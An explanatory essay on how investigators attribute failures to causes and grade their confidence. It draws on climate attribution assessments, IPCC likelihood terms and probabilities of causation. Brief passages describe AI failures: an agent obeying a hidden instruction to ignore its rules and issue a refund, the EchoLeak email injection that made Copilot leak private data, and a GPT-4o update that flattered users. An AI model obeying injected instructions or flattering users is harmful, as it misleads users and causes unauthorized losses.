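# Graded confidence in attributing failures of complex systems to their mechanisms

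## What it means to attribute a failure to a mechanism

Attributing a failure means judging how much a given cause contributed to a damaging event and stating how sure one is of that judgement. Accident investigators do this when a bridge collapses. Climate scientists have done it for single heat waves since 2004, and software engineers now do it for AI systems that delete the wrong files or pay out refunds that weren't owed. People in all these fields usually have to answer before they fully understand the system, so they grade their answer with a probability, a verbal level such as "high confidence", or both.

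### The parts of a failure

Suppose someone takes a glass jug out of the fridge and pours boiling water into it to make tea, and the jug cracks. The crack is the *failure*, an event in which a system does damage or stops doing what people rely on it for. The boiling water is the *trigger*, the change that set the failure off. The coldness of the glass and an old scratch on its outside are *contributing factors*, which did no harm alone but made the jug easier to break. The *mechanism* is the set of parts and processes through which these causes produced the crack. The inner glass heats up and expands while the outer glass is still cold, which stretches the outer surface until it breaks at the scratch, where it is weakest. A *counterfactual* is what would have happened without a supposed cause. For example, the same water might not have cracked a jug at room temperature.

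Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, sort causes in a similar way. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, using tools such as a browser or an email account. In their scheme, choices made in training and design predispose an agent to fail, and one bad design choice can contribute to a whole class of incidents. Circumstances such as a malicious web page precipitate the failure. Errors in how the agent processes its inputs or selects an action are closest to the event. They acknowledge that the line between predisposing and precipitating factors sometimes blurs. The same is true of the jug. If the tea-maker had chilled it on purpose a minute earlier, the chilling could be classed as a contributing factor or as part of the trigger. The label matters little as long as the investigator has found the factor.

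The last step before the harm is often a poor guide to the cause. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a customer-support agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to ignore its rules and refund the customer. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund the customer, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. The refund step moves the money, but it only carries out a decision the agent made one step earlier. A developer who looked only at the refund step would miss where the run went wrong.

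Contributions also don't have to add up to one. Suppose the jug would have survived if it had been warm, or if it had not been scratched. Then the cold and the scratch each made all the difference. Shah finds the same thing with agents. When a failure needs two wrong steps, checking each step while holding the other at its wrong value makes both look fully responsible, and the two effects sum to about 2. So evidence that the cold contributed is not evidence that the scratch didn't.

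### Four questions inside "why did it fail?"

Someone who asks why a cold jug cracked could be asking any of four questions: whether cold jugs crack more often than warm ones, whether the cold contributed to this crack, how it contributed, or who was at fault. People often confuse these questions and easily mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

Whether something can cause a class of events and whether it caused a single event can be very different questions. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (Dawid and Musio, 2021) describes a lawsuit that shows the difference. In 2014, more than three thousand women sued the drug company Pfizer, claiming that its drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. They had to show both that Lipitor can cause diabetes (general causation) and that it had caused theirs (specific causation). The court found that they had not established general causation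 for doses of 10, 20 and 40 milligrams, though it would consider the claim for 80. It also found that they had not established specific causation in the two cases chosen for closer study.

A cause can make a class of failures rarer and still contribute to one of them. Toughened glass breaks less often than ordinary glass, but a toughened jug occasionally shatters with nobody touching it, partly because of the stress that toughening left in the glass.

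Dawid and Musio illustrate the problem of attributing a single event to a cause with a patient, Juanita, who took 80 milligrams of Lipitor daily for three years and developed diabetes. We know that she took the drug and that she has the disease, but not whether the drug caused it. Settling that requires a comparison with a Juanita who never took the drug, and no one can observe her. Dawid and Musio argue that one can predict the effects of a treatment without counterfactuals but cannot do attribution without them. They add that counterfactuals introduce some arbitrariness, which extra information about the problem can reduce but generally not remove. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) traces the difficulty to John Stuart Mill, who remarked in 1843 that the effects of causes are far easier to study than the causes of effects.

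Smiley, Singh and colleagues explain in *How do scientists know if climate change made a heat wave* that researchers who study extreme weather ask how much more often a given kind of hurricane occurs in today's climate than it would have without human-caused warming, or how warming altered a hurricane that did occur, for example by adding to its rainfall. The answers to both questions come in degrees, so researchers ask them instead of asking whether climate change "caused" the hurricane, which calls for a yes or no.

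Knowing that something contributed to a failure does not establish how it did so. In 2025 researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal private data with no action by the user. Ezell and colleagues reviewed the public record of this flaw, known as EchoLeak. The email was clearly the trigger, and the software around the AI system clearly contributed by filtering out neither the malicious text nor the leak. The mechanism is unclear. Copilot may have failed to distinguish the hidden commands from its user's requests, or it may have distinguished them and followed the hidden commands anyway. Both explanations fit the email and the leak, but they call for different repairs. Ezell and colleagues write that investigators would need detailed logs and the system's reasoning traces, the text it writes while working towards an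 answer, to decide between them.

Asking who is at fault is different from asking what caused a failure. Dawid (2014) notes in *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective* that people most want to know the cause of a past outcome in legal cases, because they want to hold someone responsible. But responsibility depends on duties and promises as well as causes. If the manufacturer sold the jug as safe to take from the fridge and fill with boiling water, the person making tea did nothing wrong, but if the box carried a warning, perhaps they did, even though the glass cracked in the same way. Attribution as scientists and engineers practise it can inform a verdict about blame, but doesn't include that verdict.

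### Likelihood and confidence

A finding such as "the jug would have survived if it had been warm" can be uncertain in two ways, which careful assessors grade separately. *Likelihood* is the stated probability that the finding is true, and *confidence* is the quality of the evidence and understanding behind it.

Suppose a friend calculates the stresses in the glass on a spreadsheet, guessing the thickness of the wall and the depth of the scratch, and gets a 95 per cent probability that a warm jug would have survived. That likelihood is high, but confidence in it is low, because it rests on a single calculation with two guesses in it, and no one has compared the spreadsheet with a real jug. Guessing a thinner wall might have given 60 per cent. Measuring the wall and the scratch and testing the spreadsheet on a few old jugs would justify much more confidence in the answer, even if it stayed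 at 95 per cent. Confidence can also be high when the likelihood is low. If the manufacturer has poured boiling water into ten thousand chilled jugs and three hundred have cracked, we can be confident that the next chilled jug has about a 3 per cent chance of cracking.

The best-known rules for this come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. In the *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* by Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), confidence depends on the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence and on how far it agrees. It runs from "very low" to "very high", and readers should not treat it as a probability. It also differs from the "confidence" in a statistician's 95 per cent confidence interval, which is a property of a calculation. Authors should state the likelihood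 of an event, meaning its probability, only when their confidence is high or very high. By that standard, the friend should not publish the 95 per cent. Authors also may not write "about as likely as not" (a probability between 33 and 66 per cent) when they mean that they don't know.

American intelligence agencies make much the same distinction. In the *Analytic Standards* (2015) of the ODNI, the office that oversees those agencies, likelihood concerns the event and confidence concerns the basis for the analyst's judgement. Analysts must not state a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. The National Intelligence University found from senior readers' questions that they were confused when the two appeared together. *Confident, likely, or both*, a study of later IPCC reports, also notes complaints that climate authors applied the IPCC's scheme inconsistently and that the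 differences between its scales remain unclear. The distinction is sound, and I think most readers of the jug example would agree, but people find it hard to maintain in practice.

### What confidence rests on

Confidence in an attribution rests mainly on three things: records of this event and others like it, knowledge of the mechanism that gives reasons to expect this cause to have this effect, and the fidelity of the simulator. A *simulator* is any model built to imitate the system, and its fidelity is how accurately it reproduces the behaviour in question. Investigators need a simulator because they cannot observe what would have happened without the cause and have to estimate it. For the jug, the three supports would be a tally of past breakages, the physics of heated glass, and the fidelity of the spreadsheet (or of a second jug of the same make).

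Confidence in attributing extreme weather to warming depends on the strength of the evidence. Smiley and colleagues, who served on the committee behind the National Academies' *The Science of Extreme Event Attribution* (2026), report the highest confidence for extreme heat. Scientists understand how greenhouse gases warm the air, almost every region has recorded more frequent and more intense hot extremes, and climate simulators represent the process well. Tornadoes and large hail are much harder to attribute because the records are patchier and the storms depend on processes too small for global simulators to represent accurately. These confidence levels describe the evidence, not the size of the effect. Smiley and colleagues add that low confidence doesn't mean that warming has no influence on such storms.

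Agreement among the supports is weaker evidence than it seems if they depend on each other. People build a simulator from what they know of the mechanism, and they have often adjusted it to match the records. If all the supports rest on one mistaken assumption about the scratch, they will agree and still be wrong. This is why Mastrandrea and colleagues treat evidence as strongest when several independent lines of good quality agree.

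### Physical systems and learned systems

The supports for an attribution vary in strength, and they differ most between physical systems and learned ones. When a physical system fails, the relevant laws are often in textbooks, so an engineer can calculate how a steel beam bends or how hot glass swells. But investigators can't repeat the event itself. They can't break the same jug again, or rerun last August's weather with less carbon dioxide in the air. They can break a similar jug or simulate the weather, but their conclusions then depend on how similar the jug was and how good the simulator is.

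A *learned system* is one whose behaviour comes from training on data and not from a written design. The main example is a neural network, a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that a training procedure adjusts until the network's outputs fit the data. Anyone who has the weights can copy them exactly and rerun the network, with one thing changed if they like, which a bridge inspector can't do with a bridge. But the AI investigator has no equivalent of the bridge's design drawings. People write the training procedure and the software around the network, but no one writes down what each weight is for, and complete access to the weights doesn't provide that information.

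On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the system behind ChatGPT at the time, that made it flatter users excessively. OpenAI had built the system and knew what it had changed, yet Ezell and colleagues point out that the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI. The company suggested that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may together have caused the flattery. That account identifies some likely contributing factors but doesn't explain how they worked inside the network.

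Re-running a system can show that a change matters without showing why. To re-run it, an investigator needs the exact version of the weights, all the input the system received, and the settings it ran under. Those settings include the temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of each word, and the random seed, a number that fixes how the chance choices fall. If the system used tools, the investigator also needs the state those tools were in. Outsiders usually have little of this material, so Ezell and colleagues ask developers to keep it or to give investigators access to it.

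Even with all this saved, the same input may not give the same output. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) reports a test in which Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, gave a language model the same prompt 1,000 times with the temperature at zero, which should remove randomness. The lab got 80 different answers, which first differed at the 103rd token (a token is a word or piece of a word). According to the lab, as quoted by Willison (2025), the answers varied because the load on the server changed. A server handles requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the computer adds numbers, and so how it rounds them. When two candidate tokens are nearly tied, a tiny difference in rounding can decide between them, and everything after that token can then differ. When the lab switched to software whose arithmetic doesn't depend on the batch size, all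 1,000 answers were the same. Identical answers are guaranteed only while the graphics processor and software versions stay the same.

Agents add further obstacles to reproducing a failure. Chawla and Koul (2026), in *Chronicle*, point out that the world an agent's tools read from has changed since the failure, and that a run of many steps seldom goes the same way twice. Repeating some actions is also unsafe, since a re-run with live tools could send a second refund. Shah found that a model running alone on a local machine with a fixed seed replays exactly, but his demonstrations use mock tools. Chawla and Koul tested their method on six small incidents with simulated model calls. We can't tell from either result how often an investigator could reproduce a real incident on a commercial service.

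When a run cannot be repeated exactly, *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* sets a minimum standard. The investigator first re-runs the system unchanged and measures how much the outcomes vary. A difference smaller than that variation does not count as an effect.

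## How confidence is graded

Researchers who study extreme weather have published some of the most explicit grades for attributing single events. Committees of the US National Academies, which advise the American government on science, graded nine kinds of extreme weather in 2016 and again in 2026. IPCC authors instead grade each statement separately. Both schemes rely heavily on expert judgement, which raises the question of how to tell when the experts are wrong.

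### Three ratings for each kind of weather

*Attribution of Extreme Weather Events in the Context of Climate Change* (National Academies, 2016) gives each kind of event a rating of high, medium or low for each of the three supports: climate models, the observational record and the understanding of how warming changes such events.

C2ES, an American climate-policy organisation, described most of the ratings in words. Extreme heat and extreme cold each got three "high" ratings, while drought and extreme rainfall each got three "medium" ratings. Extreme snow got "medium" for simulators and for mechanism, but its record is poor. Tropical cyclones (hurricanes and typhoons), extratropical cyclones (large mid-latitude storms) and wildfires each got at least one "medium". Severe convective storms (violent thunderstorms and the hail and tornadoes they produce) got three "low" ratings.

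The reasons are clearest at the two ends of the list. For heat and cold, many places have a century or more of good temperature readings, as Weather Underground noted when the assessment came out. Thunderstorms are poorly recorded and too small for global simulators. Warming also makes the air less stable, which favours thunderstorms, but it weakens wind shear (the change of wind with height), which they need. The studies that the National Academies committee reviewed suggested that the first effect is larger, but there were few of them, and the answer could depend on which index of storminess a researcher picks. Confidence in this row is "low" partly because the committee knew of no attribution study of any single severe storm.

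Confidence is intermediate when the causal path from warming to the event has more steps or involves more causes. Heavy rain depends on moisture in the air, which increases fairly directly with temperature, though not as directly as heat waves do. Wildfires depend on past forest management and what people do in the forest, so even a perfect climate simulator would leave out part of the cause. Droughts depend partly on how people manage water. The committee had more confidence in drought studies that relied on one well-understood step, the extra evaporation that heat causes.

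The ratings have limits that the table alone may not make clear. The simulator column covers only simulators that divide the world into cells 100 kilometres across or larger, as most did at the time. Simulators with smaller cells may do better, but researchers often couldn't estimate how large these simulators' errors might be. The record column covers only parts of the world where data exist and countries share them freely.

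The committee then placed the nine kinds of event on a chart. The horizontal axis shows the third rating, how well scientists understand the effect of warming on each kind of event. The vertical axis shows how confidently they can attribute a specific event, which draws on all three ratings. The two are equal along a diagonal, the 1:1 line. For a kind of event below the line, better simulators or recovered historical records could raise confidence without any new understanding of the mechanism. The committee ruled out any position above the line because it would mean confident attribution without adequate understanding.

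That rule limits what records alone can establish. If a century of measurements showed floods becoming more common in some valley, they would support the claim that the risk had changed, but not that warming had changed it. The Pacific and Atlantic oceans go through slow natural swings that alter the frequency of extremes over decades, and the National Academies committee judged the record too short to characterise these swings reliably. Without a mechanism connecting warming to the floods, an investigator would struggle to tell whether warming or a natural swing had made them more common.

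### What changed by 2026

The National Academies published the second assessment, *Attribution of Extreme Weather and Climate Events and Their Impacts*, in July 2026. The atmospheric scientist James Hurrell chaired its 14-member committee. According to VX News' *VX Excerpt*, a paraphrase of the report's summary, the new chart has the same two axes, and the size of each bubble shows the number of published studies on that kind of event. The table below compares the 2016 ratings that C2ES reported with the 2026 positions that VX News described.

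| Kind of event | Ratings in 2016 | Position on the 2026 chart |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme heat | High for simulators, record and mechanism | Furthest along both axes |
| Extreme cold | High for all three | Next after heat |
| Heavy rainfall | Medium for all three | Next after heat (large-scale events) |
| Drought | Medium for all three | Middle |
| Tropical cyclones | Medium for at least one | Middle |
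| Wildfires | Medium for at least one | Middle |
| Snow and ice storms | Medium for simulators and mechanism, poor record | Behind the middle group |
| Extratropical cyclones | Medium for at least one | Behind the middle group |
| Severe convective storms | Low for all three | Low end of both axes |

The top and bottom of the ranking were the same in 2026 as in 2016. The 2016 committee had listed the nine kinds of event in rough order of confidence, with drought beside heavy rainfall and with tropical cyclones and wildfires below snow and ice storms. By 2026, heavy rainfall ranked above drought, and tropical cyclones and wildfires ranked above snow and ice storms. Some of this change was already visible in 2023. Wehner (2023), in *Drawing the Causal Chain*, a guide to attribution for judges, wrote that tropical cyclones and extreme rainfall would by then have moved well up and to the right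 on the 2016 chart, and that researchers had also made progress on some droughts and wildfires.

The National Academies credit the gains to better understanding, new statistical techniques, improved simulators and more data. Radar, satellites and ground stations now cover more of the world over longer periods. Researchers also run each simulator many more times. Each run contains its own random weather, so a large set of runs makes it easier to separate the effect of human-caused warming from natural variation. The extra runs added little confidence about thunderstorms, since repeating a simulation doesn't help if the simulator can't produce the storm, so the committee wants global simulators with much finer detail.

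News accounts of the 2026 grades for hurricanes and fires differ mostly because they describe different claims. Inside Climate News' *As Climate Extremes Collide, Attribution Science Evolves* lists the intensity of tropical storms and dangerous fire weather among the areas of high confidence, while Eos, the American Geophysical Union's news magazine, reports low confidence in attributing specific hurricanes and wildfires. Fire weather is the hot, dry weather in which large fires spread, and scientists can confidently attribute its increase to warming. A particular fire also depends on what was there to burn and how the fire behaved. Similarly, scientists can be confident that warming strengthens tropical storms in general but have low confidence about how it affected a particular hurricane. An event type's position on the chart is its rank among the nine types, so a place in the middle doesn't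 mean a grade of "medium".

Every kind of event lies below the 1:1 line on the new chart. VX News reports that the committee sees this as room for improvement in simulators, records and physical understanding. If the line still means what it meant in 2016, the gap represents only the room for improvement in simulators and records, because better understanding would move a point to the right and raise the highest confidence that attribution could reach. No point can lie above the line, and none reaches it, so even for heat, researchers can't yet attribute single events as confidently as their understanding would allow.

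### How the IPCC grades a statement

The IPCC bases its confidence in a statement on the evidence for it and on how far that evidence agrees. Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high. Robust evidence with high agreement gives the highest confidence, and limited evidence with low agreement gives the lowest. No formula sets the level for combinations in between, so authors have to judge it themselves. A 2012 IPCC special report rated projections of hail near the bottom, at low confidence, because few studies had modelled hail and those few disagreed.

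If confidence is high enough, authors can add a likelihood from a fixed list of terms. In the guidance note by Mastrandrea and colleagues, "virtually certain" means a probability of at least 99 per cent, "very likely" at least 90 and "likely" at least 66. Below "about as likely as not", "unlikely" means at most 33 per cent, "very unlikely" at most 10 and "exceptionally unlikely" at most 1. The bands overlap, so an author can call a finding with a probability of 95 per cent either "likely" or "very likely", and a reader who sees "likely" can't tell that the author could have used the stronger term.

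The likelihood assigned to a statement also depends on how strong the statement is. In its Fifth Assessment Report, the IPCC found it "very likely" that human influence had contributed to changes in daily temperature extremes around the world since the mid-20th century, but only "likely" that it had more than doubled the probability of heat waves in some places. The second finding has the lower rating because it is a stronger claim, so the rating doesn't by itself mean that the IPCC was less sure of human influence on heat waves.

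Wehner gives another pair of correct statements, about global warming. One is that human influence very likely caused at least half of the observed warming, which is the bottom of the range that the simulators support. The other is that, by the best estimate, human influence caused all of it, which is the centre of that range. Wehner thinks the first kind of statement, which the IPCC tends to prefer, makes scientists sound less sure than they are.

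The terms can confuse specialists too. Wehner explains "very likely" to judges as a 95 per cent confidence interval. The guidance note sets the threshold at 90 per cent and uses the term for the probability that a statement is true, which is different from a confidence interval. The slip makes little difference to his example, but it could easily mislead a lawyer comparing two reports.

Some climate scientists have tried to base confidence levels less on overall impression. Wehner reproduces a 2020 scheme by Friederike Otto and colleagues in which an assessor answers a series of yes-no questions to arrive at low, medium or high confidence. Two assessors who reach different grades can then find the question they answered differently. They still have to judge whether a simulator is good enough for a "yes", and the National Academies committee complained in 2016 that researchers had not agreed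 on when a simulator represents a kind of event well enough to use it for attribution.

Support from several independent lines of evidence is rare. According to Wehner, independent teams have reached similar conclusions using different data sets, simulators and statistical techniques in only a few cases, partly because few people do this work. Many of the data sets also aren't independent of each other.

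### From a kind of event to a single finding

A grade for a kind of event doesn't automatically apply to every study of such an event. A careless study of a heat wave, for example, doesn't earn the high grade for heat. The 2016 committee's vertical axis is based on the assumption that researchers follow the committee's recommendations. They should say what they assumed about the state of the ocean and atmosphere, estimate the change in both the event's size and its frequency, and attach a statement of confidence to the result.

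A careful study of an unusual event can also warrant less confidence than the general grade for that kind of event. Wehner will say in advance that almost any heat wave in the United States today is about 2 to 2.5°C hotter than it would have been without climate change. He makes an exception for heat waves that break records by a wide margin, such as the 2021 heat wave in the Pacific Northwest. That event was so far outside previous experience that it violated assumptions of the statistical theory behind the estimate, and he says that only less definite statements are possible. Heat waves have the highest confidence grade of any kind of extreme weather, but that grade would overstate how well researchers can estimate climate change's effect on this one.

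Confidence also depends on location. In late June 2026, three days of intense rain led to floods that killed about 100 people in Ivory Coast, Ghana, Nigeria and Togo. Carbon Brief's *Cited 21 July 2026* (2026) reports an analysis that found climate change had made the rain about five times more likely. Joyce Kimutai, its lead author, said that the observations contained a strong signal of climate change but the simulators did not reproduce it. Most of the simulators' developers work in the global north and did not build them for West African weather. Heavy rainfall is near the top of the 2026 chart, but here one of the three supports, the simulators, was missing. The finding may well be right, and Kimutai argues that the simulators are underestimating the change, but it deserves less confidence than the same number would for a flood in a region where simulators and observations agree.

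The question also has to be clear before the answer is graded. In July 2010, western Russia was more than 5°C hotter than average. Researchers ran an atmospheric simulator hundreds of times each for the climates of the 1960s and the 2000s. Heat on that scale occurred about once in 99 years in the 1960s runs and once in 33 years in the 2000s runs. But the National Academies note that the temperature of a once-in-33-years heat wave rose only slightly. So "high confidence that warming affected the Russian heat wave" would be incomplete, because a reader couldn't tell whether the effect was large or small.

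### Judgement without a score

No one has checked any of these grades, which is an obvious objection to them. The 2016 committee wrote that its ratings came from the literature and from "committee deliberation and judgment". The ratings weren't based on how often earlier findings about heat or thunderstorms had proved right. A weather forecaster who gives a 70 per cent chance of rain on a hundred days can count how many were wet. An attribution finding can't be checked this way because it is partly about a world without human-caused warming, which nobody can observe. Researchers studying some other systems can introduce a cause themselves and count how often a method finds it, but they can't do that with the atmosphere.

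The ratings can also be hard to trace to the evidence. The committee rated extreme cold "high" for simulators. Yet the National Academies chapter on cold notes that few researchers had evaluated how well simulators reproduce the frequency and intensity of extreme cold, and that simulators may not reproduce well the calm, clear nights when cold air settles near the ground and temperatures fall lowest. Perhaps the committee gave more weight to another finding in the chapter, that cold extremes have become rarer mainly because average temperatures have risen, which simulators reproduce well. That would be a reasonable basis for the rating, but it isn't in the table.

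The 2016 committee accepted much of this. It wrote that the field lacked clear standards and that some studies did not even try to check whether their simulator was adequate. It proposed choosing events by a rule fixed in advance, such as including every day when rainfall exceeds the local 99th percentile. Researchers could then use skill scores like those used in weather forecasting to test whether simulators predict the right number of such events on average. The sample would have to include events that warming makes rarer, such as cold spells.

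This would test only half the comparison. It would show whether a simulator gets today's weather right, but not whether it correctly simulates the weather of a world without warming. A simulator that passed would still deserve more trust on both, especially if it had also reproduced how extremes changed as the planet warmed. The committee thought heat waves and cold waves might be the best candidates for testing attribution methods, so the first scores would probably come from the events where confidence is already highest and would be of little use for judging work on thunderstorms.

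Counting published findings can't replace such a test. Researchers tend to study events that hit populous areas, and they study cold spells less often because warming makes them rarer. *In-depth* (Pidcock, 2016) quotes Gabriele Hegerl, a member of the 2016 committee, as saying that counting the studies that found a human influence would give "a biased picture". Even an unbiased count would not show how often those findings were right.

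Ten years later, the 2026 committee still asked researchers to develop a common framework with recommended best practices. It also asked the groups that publish attribution findings within days of a disaster to undergo periodic peer review. Peer review can catch a badly chosen simulator or an unstated assumption, but it doesn't show how often the groups' findings are correct.

Readers can at least criticise the reasons for the grades. Someone who thinks the rating for thunderstorms is too low can point to a better simulator or a longer record, and the committee would have to say why that wasn't enough. Columbia Law School observed when the 2016 assessment appeared that people had been arguing over climate change and individual disasters without scientific standards that all sides accepted. Grades with stated criteria improve on that, even if the criteria are rough. Pidcock adds that the 2016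 committee knew the field but wasn't involved in the research it assessed. The second claim isn't entirely true, since the chapter on kinds of event cites a 2011 attribution study led by Francis Zwiers, a committee member. In a small field it would be hard to find experts with no such ties.

The order of the grades is easier to defend than any claim about how reliable each grade is. Two committees, ten years apart, had the most confidence in attributing heat and the least in attributing severe storms, for reasons that anyone can check. The committees weren't fully independent, because the second was updating the first's work, but it had ten years of new studies and could have reversed the order. The assessments don't show, however, whether high-confidence attributions are right 95% of the time or 80%.

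Political critics have mostly attacked the authors' motives. Roger Pielke Jr., of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, called the second assessment "stealth advocacy" for lawsuits against energy companies. According to Eos, he said this on the day of the committee's first meeting, so he can't have been criticising its grades. Republican members of Congress alleged bias in a letter in April 2026, three months before the committee published.

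Mann (2026), in *Comments on National Academy of Sciences Report on Climate Change*, makes a more specific criticism from the opposite direction, arguing that the committee was too cautious about changes in the summer jet stream, the band of strong wind high above the middle latitudes. Large waves in the jet stream sometimes grow and stall, which holds heat or rain over one region for days. Mann and his colleagues found that such episodes have roughly tripled in half a century, from about one a summer to three. The committee wrote that no one had yet "definitively linked" the change to human-caused warming, which Mann calls misleading. But the study he quotes reports only that the increase "aligns with" conditions that warming favours. That is a weaker claim than a definitive link, so the committee's wording seems defensible.

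Mann's other point, that current simulators reproduce these stalled waves poorly, is harder to answer. If warming makes the waves more common, a simulator that leaves them out will tend to underestimate the effect of warming on long heat waves and floods. A grade of low or medium confidence can't convey this bias, because it indicates how much to trust an estimate but not whether the truth is more likely to be above or below it.

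## The probability that a cause was necessary or sufficient

A grade such as "medium confidence" describes the evidence behind an attribution. The finding itself is usually numerical, for example that warming made a heat wave three times as likely. Many people mistake such a finding for the probability that the heat wave would not have happened without warming, which requires extra assumptions to work out. The computer scientist Judea Pearl worked out the formal relation between the two in 1999, and Hannart, Pearl, Otto, Naveau and Ghil (2016) applied his theory to extreme weather.

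### Two frequencies and four measures

The calculation starts from two probabilities. P1 is the probability of the event with the cause and P0 is its probability without the cause, and investigators estimate both from records or a simulator. The *probability ratio* is P1/P0. The *fraction of attributable risk* (FAR) is the share of the event's present probability that would disappear without the cause:

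FAR = 1 − P0/P1

If a kind of flood has a 4 per cent chance each year with warming and a 1 per cent chance without it, the risk ratio is 4 and the fraction of attributable risk (FAR) is 0.75.

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, set out two measures that concern single cases rather than kinds of event. The *probability of necessity* is the probability that the event would not have happened without the cause, given that both occurred. Juanita, the patient who developed diabetes after taking Lipitor, wants to know this probability for her own case. The *probability of sufficiency* is the probability that adding the cause would have produced the event, given that both were absent. A healthy person deciding whether to start taking the drug needs this measure.

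Frequencies alone don't determine either probability, because nobody sees the same patient both with and without the drug. Two assumptions fill the gap. The first is *no confounding*, which means that nothing influences both whether the cause is present and whether the event occurs. The second is *no prevention* (statisticians call it monotonicity), which means that the cause never stops an event that would otherwise have happened. If both hold, then:

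Probability of necessity = 1 − P0/P1 = FAR

Probability of sufficiency = (P1 − P0) / (1 − P0)

The probability that the cause is both necessary and sufficient, meaning the event would happen with it and not without it, is then P1 − P0.

### The 2010 Russian heat wave

*Reconciling two approaches to attribution of the 2010 Russian heat wave* (Otto, Massey and colleagues, 2012) reports simulations in which the heat wave occurred once in 99 years in the 1960s runs and once in 33 years in the 2000s runs. P0 is therefore 1/99 and P1 is 1/33, so the ratio P1/P0 is 3 and the FAR is 0.67.

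To calculate the other two measures, suppose that 990 Julys each have a cool version and a warm version, with 10 heat waves in the cool versions and 30 in the warm ones. If warming never prevents a heat wave, the 10 Julys with heat waves in the cool climate also have them in the warm one. The other 20 of the 30 needed the warming, so the probability of necessity is 20/30, or 0.67. Of the 980 Julys with no heat wave in the cool climate, 20 have one in the warm climate, so the probability of sufficiency is 20/980, or about 0.02. Warming was probably necessary for the heat wave but far from sufficient. The heat also needed a high-pressure system that stayed over western Russia for weeks, and most Julys don't have one in either climate.

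Now drop the second assumption. Perhaps warming shifts the weather about, so that it prevents some heat waves while causing others. At the extreme, it prevents all 10 of the old ones and causes 30 new ones, and then every heat wave in the warm climate needed the warming. The probability of necessity therefore lies somewhere between 0.67 and 1. The general bounds, when the cause makes the event more common and there is no confounding, are:

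1 − P0/P1 ≤ probability of necessity ≤ the smaller of 1 and (1 − P0)/P1

The probability of sufficiency changes little, staying between 0.02 and 0.03, because at most 30 of the 980 Julys can gain a heat wave.

Pairing the Julys overlooks how chaotic weather is. Without warming, July 2010 would have had different weather, not the same weather a degree cooler. If that weather had been drawn at random from the cooler climate, a once-in-99-years heat wave would almost certainly not have occurred, and the probability of necessity would be 0.99. But the same reasoning would give 0.99 for anything that randomly changed the weather, even if it made heat waves no more common. The FAR measures only the change in frequency due to warming, so it is more informative, though it may understate necessity.

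#### Why two studies seemed to disagree

Before Otto and colleagues published, two teams had reached seemingly opposite conclusions about the same heat wave. Dole and colleagues (2011) called it "mainly natural in origin". Rahmstorf and Coumou (2011) estimated an 80 per cent probability that the July record would not have been set without the warming since 1980, and wrote that this contradicted Dole's team.

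Otto and colleagues found support for both conclusions in one set of simulations. The temperature of a once-in-33-years July rose by about 1°C between the 1960s and the 2000s. That is less than a fifth of the excess heat in July 2010, so most of the excess was natural. The same 1°C tripled the chance of a July at least as hot as 2010's, so most of that risk came from the warming.

A small shift can do this because temperatures quickly become rarer the further they are from the average. Suppose July temperatures follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.25°C. A July at least 5.2°C above average then comes about once a century. If the whole curve moves up by 1°C, a July that hot is only 4.2°C above the new average and comes about once in 32 years, or about three times as often.

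Rahmstorf and Coumou had found that warming made a new record about five times as likely, which gives a FAR of 0.8. Saying there was an 80 per cent probability that the record would not have been set without warming treats the FAR as a probability of necessity. This also assumes that warming never prevents a record, which the wording doesn't mention. Otto and colleagues preferred to say that the probability had risen by a factor of five, which doesn't require that assumption.

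#### What the numbers depend on

Otto and colleagues called their results "illustrative only". Their simulator ran 3°C too hot over western Russia and produced too wide a spread of air pressure patterns, so they shifted and rescaled its output before counting heat waves. The fraction of attributable risk (FAR) for heat waves depends on the exact threshold, and therefore on that correction. They also counted all the warming between the 1960s and the 2000s as the cause, so other studies are needed to show how much of it people produced.

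They also estimated from temperature records that a July like that of 2010 would occur once in 1,000 years if they ignored the warming trend, and once in 250 years if they included it. The table below compares these figures with the simulated ones. Its last row uses the bell curve from the illustration above and a much looser definition of the event.

| Event and source | P0 | P1 | Ratio | FAR | Probability of sufficiency |
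|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July as hot as 2010, simulator | 1/99 | 1/33 | 3 | 0.67 | 0.02 |
| July as hot as 2010, temperature records | 1/1,000 | 1/250 | 4 | 0.75 | 0.003 |
| July hotter than the 1960s average, bell curve | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1.3 | 0.26 | 0.34 |

The simulator and the records give very different estimates of how rare the event was but similar ratios, so their FARs are close while their probabilities of sufficiency differ about sevenfold. The last row shows that the definition of the event matters as much as the data. Warming was probably unnecessary for an above-average July, since half of Julys were that warm without it, but it comes much closer to guaranteeing one. Someone can make warming look essential by defining the event narrowly, or incidental by defining it broadly, so readers should check the definition before comparing two FARs.

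### When the assumptions fail

Confounding can make the FAR badly wrong. Tian and Pearl invent a lawsuit over the death of Mr A, who took a drug that relieves a disease's symptoms. In a randomised trial, 16 of every 1,000 patients who received the drug died, compared with 14 of every 1,000 who didn't. The FAR is only 0.125, and the manufacturer argues that the drug probably didn't kill Mr A. But he chose to take the drug, and among patients who chose for themselves, 2 of every 1,000 users died, compared with 28 of every 1,000 non-users.

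Together with the trial, those figures prove that the drug killed Mr A, even though on their own they suggest that it saves lives. Take 2,000 patients, half of whom chose the drug. The trial implies that 28 of them would have died if nobody had taken it. Since 28 non-users did die, they account for all of those deaths. So none of the users would have died without the drug, and it must have killed the two who did die. The probability of necessity is therefore 1, even without the no-prevention assumption.

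If that assumption does hold, there is a general correction. Call the observed death rates among users and non-users Q1 and Q0, keep P0 for the rate when nobody takes the drug, and let B be the share of all patients who both took it and died:

Probability of necessity = (1 − Q0/Q1) + (Q0 − P0)/B

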